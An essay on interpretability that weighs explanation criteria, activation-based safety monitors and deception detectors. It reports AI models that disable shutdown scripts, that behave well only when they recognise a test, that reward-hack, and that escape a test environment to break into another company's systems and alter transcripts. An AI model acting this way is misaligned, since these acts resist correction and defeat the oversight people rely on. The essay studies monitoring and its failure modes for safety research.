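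The error detector could do well on stability if retraining produced the same direction each time, but its faithfulness, completeness and causal validity would be unknown until someone intervened on that direction.

Human interpretability differs from the other criteria. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises the share of people's predictions that are correct. If the model answers 70% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time. With the detector's readings, they will be right every time, an improvement of 30 percentage points. Counting the readings as an explanation would therefore give a high score to something nobody understands. To avoid this, researchers would have to show people an explanation of the detector and withhold its readings.

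Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could be just as good, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that studies with people are slow and expensive. The framework is probably most useful for showing which tests are missing, such as when a feature is well labelled but nobody has intervened on it.

### Understanding by degrees

These requirements may seem too strict. We say that people understand car engines, though few of them could build one, and that a mechanic understands an engine better than a driver does. Many philosophers accept that understanding comes in degrees, unlike the truth of a single statement.

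Some, including Catherine Elgin in *True Enough* (2017), also argue that people can understand something through an explanation that is partly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but someone who knows the law understands why halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Leaving out the size of the molecules even helps, because it shows that their size hardly matters here. Similarly, "attend to the largest number and copy it" is a good explanation of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, although it ignores several small terms in the calculation.

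If this is right, an incomplete label can still give us some understanding of a feature. The account of the curve detectors is valuable even though it doesn't explain their response to perpendicular lines. We could also understand the error detector a little if we knew what suppressing it does.

A wrong simplification can feel just as illuminating as a right one. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. Experts can have the same trouble. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that published different explanations of how a network performs the same algebraic task. Both explanations seemed valid but were inconsistent.

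This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of understanding, but not to give up on idealisation. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails, such as when a gas is close to liquefying, and can measure the error. A simplified account of a feature deserves similar trust if researchers know where it fails and how badly. The description "references to coffee" met this standard for the "coff" feature only after someone had tested the feature on the word "coffin".

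### When the criteria disagree

Partial explanations of the same component can be good in different ways, so there may be no single best one. Here are three accounts of the curve detectors:

| | The original weights | The hand-built network | The word "curves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | Exact | Close for drawn curves, worse with colour and texture | Good mainly for strong activations |
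| Brevity | Tens of thousands of numbers | A small program | One word |
| Rebuilding without copying | No | Yes | No |

The weights give the best predictions, the word is the shortest of the three, and only the hand-built network shows that someone could reconstruct the neurons from an account of how they work.

Even measures of the same quality can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the parts of an input responsible for a model's output. They prove that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are:

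- *sufficiency*, which asks whether the output stays the same if we keep only the parts that the explanation mentions
- *comprehensiveness*, which asks whether the output changes if we remove those parts

Suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant either has a low income and wants a large loan, or has missed payments and a short credit history. An applicant with all four problems asks why the model refused. "Low income and a large loan" is a sufficient explanation, since those two facts alone would lead to a refusal. But it isn't comprehensive, because the model would still refuse based on the other two facts if both were removed. "A large loan and a short credit history" is comprehensive, because the model would approve the loan without those facts, but it isn't sufficient, because they wouldn't lead to a refusal on their own.

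Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is simply wrong. "Accurately reflecting the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, and people have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to change would benefit more from the second explanation, while someone checking whether the model follows a particular rule might prefer the first.

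Their analysis covers only explanations in terms of inputs, but components can raise the same problem. In the earlier example of two nodes that both copy an input, each node is sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary. Studying one node is enough to learn one way the network produces the output, but stopping the output requires finding both.

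## Whether detection is enough for safety monitoring

A company that uses an AI model for sensitive work may mainly want to know whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. A monitor that reads the model's activations could raise an alarm when this happens, and the people who respond might not need a description of the features behind it. The argument for relying on such monitors goes roughly as follows:

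1. A safety monitor has to raise an alarm when a model misbehaves, and seldom at other times.
2. Researchers can measure how reliably it does this by counting misses and false alarms, without a full description of what the monitor detects.
3. Some monitors are already reliable enough to be useful.
4. So researchers can make AI safer with monitors they can't fully explain.

Two interpretability teams that used to aim for complete explanations now work on something close to this basis.

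### How two teams changed course

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) calls the new approach *pragmatic interpretability*. A researcher starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a *proxy task* that measures progress on it with today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

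Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed the team. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that carry out long tasks and write long chains of reasoning. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how well they reconstructed activations using few features, but found it hard to say what a given improvement was useful for. They learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, partly because simpler methods often did better.

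Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from the model's activations as it worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, says that the ambitious work on near-complete understanding did not help here.

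The subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it caused some of the 8%. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it happened.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, which proved difficult. It now gives more priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

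People may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Anthropic therefore accepts the third premise only in the weak sense that the alarms are worth having.

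OpenAI also uses alarms of this kind as part of a larger system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its layers in order, starting with activation probes, then a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people.

### What people need after an alarm

The first premise is true of the first layer of such a system, but the people who receive its alerts need more than an alarm. For example, Nanda and colleagues had a model solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

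A perfect detector of disabled shutdown scripts would have caught every case, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model was resisting human control or had misunderstood the task. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. In later work by Palisade, a research group, some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so confusion may not explain the behavior in every model.

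In the investigation, the researchers needed to explain one kind of behaviour, and they did so without describing any features. Lindsey likewise expects interpretability to help researchers find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the action. Explanations therefore matter for safety, but they can be much narrower than a full description of the model, and researchers can look for them after an alarm.

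### Plain probes and SAE features

The second premise is clearly right for properties that people can label. Researchers can test a probe for French on labelled passages not used to train it. Its misses and false alarms show how reliable it is on similar text, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

Nanda and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features mostly did no better than plain probes on data unlike the training set. They had expected the SAE probes to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn some accident of its training examples. They mention one exception, a study of detecting personal information in which SAE features seemed to make better classifiers, although they did worse when the data was only in English.

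This agrees with the results on photographs and first letters described earlier, where plain classifiers beat SAE features. The pattern makes sense given Nanda's point in the talk that linear probes and steering do better than SAEs when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. He says SAEs are good at suggesting ideas when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

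The choice of detector also matters much more for some tasks than for others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares detectors on a large collection of datasets. On one dataset, all the scores lie between 0.991 and 1, while on another, from a standard set of language tests, they range from 0.551 to 0.856. A method's good result on one property is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect another, so researchers have to test each detector on the property it is meant to detect.

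These comparisons support the view that detection is enough for safety monitoring. A readable label doesn't seem to make a feature more useful for monitoring, and a probe described only by the name of its training data often works best.

Some probes detect things that matter for safety. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when checking the written reasoning.

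To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked at the internet text that activates it most. One passage is about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast in ordinary use. Another is about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. These passages have little to do with the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction doesn't just represent some feature of the code. But as Bricken and colleagues warned, the examples that activate a feature most can make it look more specific than it is, so we can't tell from them how often there will be false alarms.

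The extra cases show that the probes add something to the other monitor, but we can't tell from them how many cases were missed, because a case that both monitors missed wouldn't appear in the comparison.

### The missing examples of deception

The hardest case for the second premise is a model that deceives people deliberately. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet measure how well a detector would find this. All three also helped to write *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, so the objection comes from people who favour the pragmatic approach. In outline:

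1. To measure the misses and false alarms of a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. Whether an example counts depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do.
3. In current language models, both are hard to establish.
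4. So researchers lack the examples they need, and a high score on the existing ones doesn't show that a detector will find strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues use a scale from animal research to explain what counts as strategic deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. Only a poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is being strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, since it may have learned a response to a name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

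Experiments can help separate these cases. If the dog keeps whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers can similarly change the evidence a model has about its audience and see whether its answers change. But many test sets don't include such experiments.

Another difficulty is that models readily play roles. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has hidden a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK's scoring. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt was likely to have, it very often suggested an AI researcher, but it seldom did so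 for prompts from real applications. The model may have been playing a part, much like an actor who says something false on stage without deceiving anyone.

Role-play makes the results of the best-known deception probes harder to interpret. "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) uses a scenario in which the model plays a trading program called Alpha. Alpha receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A probe that separates the false answers from the honest ones has detected a real difference, but it could be the difference between playing a dishonest character and playing an honest one. Researchers can't assume that a model deceiving its actual users would be in the same internal state.

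A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its answers would count as lies if they were labeled by comparing them with the facts, but Gemini may have been giving the answer it thought was right. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the role as soon as it was told to stop.

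Sometimes a model that appears to be deceiving is trying to follow awkward instructions. In one test, the prompt said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then wrote that it had done so on purpose, so someone who looked only at the letter would mistakenly record a successful deception.

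### Whether the objection calls for a full description

With enough reliably labeled examples, researchers could test a probe for deception without a full description of deception inside the model, or any knowledge of the weights that contribute to the probe's reading. Even if they knew every one of those weights, they would still have to decide whether the computation amounts to deceiving someone.

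Researchers lack a good account of the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so someone who knows two of them can make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, people usually know the desires, such as food or escape, and can work out the beliefs from what the animal does. With a language model, they often know neither the desires nor the beliefs, and in a conversation its only actions are further statements. Studying models that act, for instance by writing and running code, should make this easier, because their actions can contradict their statements.

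This is close to Chalmers's demand that interpretability research identify a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. It is less than a full description of any component but much more than a label and a score.

A detector can also fail because a probe works on new examples only if they share something inside the model with the examples it was trained on. Questioning people can expose lies partly because liars tend to be stressed, though people can lie without being stressed. Similarly, a model may or may not have a single feature that is active whenever it lies. Smith and colleagues compare a model without such a feature to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Opponents can see the pattern, but the program need not represent discovered attacks, since its search can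 produce each one separately. If a model's deceptions arose in this way, a probe trained on some of them might not detect the others.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether a probe trained on role-play also works on strategic deception. They don't predict that detectors will fail, but a company would want to check before it paused a model's release because of a probe's readings.

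### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

Even with good error rates, an alarm's usefulness would still depend on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose a company monitors a million transcripts, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) involve deception. Its monitor catches 95% of the deceptive transcripts and gives a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
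| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.9%, so an alarm alone is not proof of deception.

The monitor is still valuable as a filter. An alarm raises the probability of deception from 0.01% to 0.9%, and the company has only 10,094 transcripts to examine instead of a million. Suppose that a second, slower check confirms 90% of the real cases and mistakenly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, which people could read in a few days. This is a good reason to run probes that need little compute first and more demanding checks later, as OpenAI does. However, each extra stage misses some real cases. Here the two stages together find about 86% of them, compared with 95% for the first stage alone.

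False alarms matter much less when misbehaviour is common. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in between 50% and 96% of runs. At a rate of 50%, about 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct. With the same error rates, a probe could therefore be excellent for noticing reward hacking during training but nearly useless, on its own, for accusing a model of rare misbehaviour.

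### When the alarm stays silent

People can investigate an alarm and often find out whether it was right. Nobody investigates when there is no alarm, so it is easy to mistake the absence of alarms for evidence of safety.

How much can be inferred from silence depends on the sensitivity. If a transcript doesn't trigger the alarm, the odds that it is deceptive change by a factor of

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

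With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. With a sensitivity of 10%, it is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is hardly any change. For the million transcripts in the example, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Deceptive transcripts missed | Chance that a silent transcript is deceptive | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1 in 198,000 | 10,094 |
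| 50% | 50 | 1 in 19,800 | 10,049 |
| 10% | 90 | 1 in 11,000 | 10,009 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

The monitor in the last row is worthless, because it is equally likely to flag honest and deceptive transcripts. But the total number of alarms is nearly the same in every row, so the company couldn't use it to tell which monitor it had. It would have to check how many of the alarms were real, and even then it wouldn't know whether one real case in 10,000 alarms meant a bad monitor or a model that was rarely deceptive.

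The second premise is therefore only half right for rare misbehaviour. The company can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary use. If it treated all million transcripts as honest, it would estimate a rate of 1.0094% for the first monitor, close to the true rate of 1%. But to estimate the sensitivity, it needs confirmed cases of the misbehaviour, and Smith and colleagues think researchers don't have these for strategic deception.

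The 0% misbehaviour rate in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misleadingly reassuring, because the tests had largely lost the ability to reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers discovered this only because they had another way to examine the model.

A monitor can also produce no alerts because nobody has switched it on. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running. Henry points out that critics who cite the incident as proof that monitoring fails are therefore wrong about what happened. However, OpenAI's estimate of what the monitor would have done is weaker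 evidence than a test, and the lack of alerts before the break-in isn't evidence that the agents were behaving safely or that the monitor had failed.

Anyone who claims a model is safe because a monitor found nothing should confirm that the monitor was working, and state what it was reading and how often it detects known cases of the same problem. Without that detection rate, readers can't tell whether the problem was absent or the monitor missed it.

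### Combining independent monitors

Defenders of detection can reply that nobody should depend on a single monitor. If two monitors each miss 30% of cases and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 9%. But if they miss the same cases, together they will still miss 30%, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed.

Pairing a probe on activations with a model that reads written reasoning seems promising because the two use different evidence. Goodfire's probes found cases that the models reading the reasoning missed. After the Hugging Face incident, the independent evaluator METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A monitor that reads activations doesn't rely on the transcript being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise used other methods to check what their NLAs suggested about Opus 4.6.

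However, two monitors may be less independent than they look. If researchers label a probe's training examples by reading the model's reasoning, the probe will learn from cases in which the model stated its intentions. Smith and colleagues warn that such a probe may detect only deception that the model puts into words, which a monitor that reads the reasoning would have found anyway. Nanda and colleagues make the same point about proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception.

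Two independent monitors can be used to estimate sensitivity without a complete set of labels. Suppose that people confirm 60 cases found by monitor A and 50 found by monitor B, and that 30 of these are the same cases. B found 30 of A's 60, so its sensitivity is about 50%. The 50 cases it found are therefore about half the total, which would be about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. But if the monitors aren't independent, because some cases are easy for both and others are hard for both, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of the total will be too low. The method is least reliable for cases that neither monitor can detect, which matter most here.

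### Models with planted faults

Another reply is to create the missing examples by planting faults, as researchers did when they tested NLAs with hidden aims and secret words. Testers then know almost exactly what a monitor should find. If it finds all of 59 planted cases, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is probably at least 95%, since a less sensitive monitor would have less than a 5% chance of finding them all (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

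A detector that catches planted faults may not catch faults of other kinds. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about planted faults when they began their work but became less so. Training a model to lie more often may give it a reflex, and a detector that responds to the reflex might not respond to planned deception. They raise this question about models trained to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in their input.

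A more ambitious method is to plant a false belief by training a model on many invented documents in which the belief is true, so that researchers know what the model believes even when it says something else. They then have to check that the belief took hold, using the same methods as for any other belief. In one study that Smith and colleagues discuss, the method sometimes failed, more often when the belief was implausible. If researchers also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check by asking, but they can choose a belief that affects the model's behavior in other ways. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may write differently even if it has learned never to mention that belief, which gives researchers some evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says it believes.

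Planted faults can also be too easy to find. Nanda and colleagues admire an exercise in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it. But the second group had a dataset that included suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a clever search for those documents. Nanda and colleagues aren't sure this would work on a goal nobody had planted.

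Tests on planted faults are much better at showing that a monitor is inadequate than at showing that it is adequate. A monitor that misses an obvious planted fault shouldn't reassure anyone, but one that finds them all has only passed a necessary test, and how far that result applies to other faults is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also tests on recorded incidents, audits its current traffic and has testers deliberately look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents are more realistic than planted faults, but they include only the ones that somebody noticed.

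### Smaller claims

The most convincing reply is to replace "this probe detects deception", which nobody can currently test properly, with a narrower claim, such as "this probe responds to 95% of the cases in which a model playing a trader conceals an illegal tip, and to 1% of its honest reports". The narrower claim would be easy to test, and it could be true whatever deception turns out to be.

Smith and colleagues consider the more general task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false. Deception often involves such statements, and they should be easier to elicit than deception itself. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines in a story count. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying behaviour that models already show in realistic tasks, such as reward hacking. This behaviour may not involve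 a plan to deceive, but it is harmful, and researchers can say much more precisely what a detector of it should find.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, objects that this changes the subject. If methods have to beat simple alternatives on a measurable task, researchers will keep the ones that score well, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post argues that tools like NLAs fail at both understanding and performance, since people can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may be made up. It concludes that researchers should choose one goal or the other.

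Using proxy tasks and seeking understanding seem at least partly compatible. Nanda and colleagues point out that a proxy task can test understanding, for example when researchers use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention nobody has tried. The objection to proxy tasks is stronger as a warning about how people will use them. A team that can show a rising score has little reason to ask whether the score still measures what the team cares about, and Nanda and colleagues urge researchers to keep asking.

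Smaller claims are also easier to misuse, because people tend to remember a detector's name and forget the conditions attached to it. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

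A monitor tested only on role-play can still justify opening a transcript, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Treating a lack of alerts as a reason to release a model, or to let it work unsupervised, would require knowing how often the monitor misses real cases. Nanda has come to doubt that interpretability alone will provide that kind of assurance. In the introduction to an interview, Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

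## Whether a full description is achievable

Cammarata shared Nanda's pessimism for years, but argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence that networks are tangled, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata worked on the curve detectors at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. If the essay is right, incomplete labels reflect an early stage of the research. Others think that no person could use a full description of a large network, however good the tools become.

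### How a neuron grows

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If it is right, a network could combine unrelated features in many ways that work about equally well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that neurons aren't a natural unit for people to study, and trained sparse autoencoders instead.

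Cammarata thinks that the way most of these mixtures developed explains them. In what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones, each of which can lead to others. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, because "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common without "diy" to connect them. The things the neuron responds to are related somewhat like Wittgenstein's games, where neighbours resemble each other but distant members may not.

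The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it was responding to a V shape that both have, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different things about small networks. If superposition makes a network combine unrelated things in one neuron when it runs out of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained an improved InceptionV1 at sizes that varied by a factor of 300 and found that the smaller versions had broader neurons instead. A small version might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.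 With a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% were.

The essay also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons could recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata says nothing in the network does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

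This is good evidence against the best-known examples of superposition. But the growth account needs a control too, because a patient reader can connect almost any two things in a few steps, such as "coffee" to "boots" through "cup" and "football". Researchers could check copies of a model saved during training to see whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". They could also mix up the examples from several neurons and count how often a judge still finds a story that connects them. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports the same pattern everywhere, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

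Even if every neuron were readable, some superposition would remain. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed direction to activations with only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. A researcher could know what every neuron responds to and still have to work out how these outputs combine.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's main figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of *neuron poles* had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

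A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models like this one, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. SiLU is a function that is close to zero when g is well below zero and close to g when g is large. The neuron then adds a**w** to the model's activations, where **w** is its output direction. With g = 3 and u = 2, it adds about 5.7**w**. With g = 3 and u = −2, it subtracts the same amount. The two signs have opposite effects and can respond to different text, so it makes sense to count them separately.

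For comparison, Cammarata cites the 2023 project in which GPT-4 labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. About 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and different tests. The 2023 project scored labels by how well they predicted activations. The newer audit tested whether a neuron has one main function, and a neuron could have one even if its label were too vague to predict its activations well.

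The number of jobs counted for a neuron also depends on how many of its weak activations a researcher examines. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. Suppose that it is active on 1,000 tokens and exceeds half of its maximum activation on 20 of them. A researcher who looks only at those 20 might see only passages about the ship. One who looks at the strongest 10% would see 80 more passages, which might be about other voyages or steam engines. Cammarata opposes a standard cutoff and would rather trust each neuron's own range of activation.

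People can also disagree about what counts as one job. The *Titanic*, other voyages and steam engines could be three jobs or one, "travel in the age of steam". Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages and thinks it matters little whether they are grouped together. Cammarata is more concerned with *why* things share a neuron. In smaller samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one job, since a neuron could have four related jobs.

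Sometimes the tools make a neuron seem more complicated than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the text before each token. Often, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

A full description has to cover activations of every strength, so a perfect score on strong activations would not be enough. For example, only a quarter of the Arabic feature's weak activations were on Arabic, so its label leaves out most of them. However, the audit suggests that researchers can find sensible descriptions for the strong activations of most neurons, which few people expected in 2023.

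### How much the model uses weak activations

Leaving out weak activations would matter less if the model hardly used them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%.

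They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they switched a neuron off and supplied values predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. Text written from the descriptions could also activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

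The 95% is limited evidence, because random text contains few near misses, as in the earlier example of the neuron for the year 2000. The 73% is better evidence because it depends on predicting activity token by token, but it leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained in the range where descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depended more on stronger activations, which they could also describe more precisely. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

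An average loss can hide rare failures. If removing the weak activations ruined one answer in 1,000 and left the others unchanged, the average would hardly change. For this reason, testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings known to make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around safety training.

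The results may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
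| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is still much higher. At ten words per neuron, describing every neuron that mattered for one token would take 2.86 million words. Grouping similar neurons would shorten the list, and many would recur from token to token, but no person could read such a list to find out why the model chose a word.

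Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons kept excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that expert's neurons raises the figure to about 18%. The result could also depend on the choice of a mixture-of-experts model. In two other models of this kind, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

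These results don't contradict the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. A model could have perfectly readable neurons and still use hundreds of thousands of them at a time.

### Whether a trained network has a short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave a reason to expect a permanent limit. They take understanding to require a description compact enough for a person to work with. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but what the trained network has learned about many kinds of objects is contained in millions of weights, and there may be no compact way to describe it. They conclude that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn are likewise far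 easier to understand than the brains themselves. Barez and colleagues similarly write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

Most possible networks have no short description. For example, a million weights of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but there are fewer than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to a million bits, so nearly all settings need a longer one.

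Trained networks are not typical settings of the weights, however. The training code, the data and the random numbers used in training together determine the weights, at least on hardware that always does the arithmetic the same way, so they amount to a full description. For a language model, this description is enormous because it includes all the training text. For AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, it could be quite short, but nobody could use it to explain one of AlphaZero's moves without running the program. The question is therefore whether a network has a short description that people can use.

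Requiring a person to grasp the whole description also seems too strict. Nobody knows all of chemistry, but chemists can look up the part they need. A very long description of a network could be useful in the same way if people, or AI agents working for them, could consult one part without reading the others. Cammarata's hope of running experiments "at agentic scale" depends on something like this.

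Whether the weights can be compressed probably depends on the part of the network. A small program reproduced much of what the curve detectors do. Facts are harder to compress, because knowing who wrote one novel doesn't help anyone work out who wrote another. A complete description of a model therefore has to be at least as long as the list of unrelated facts it has learned.

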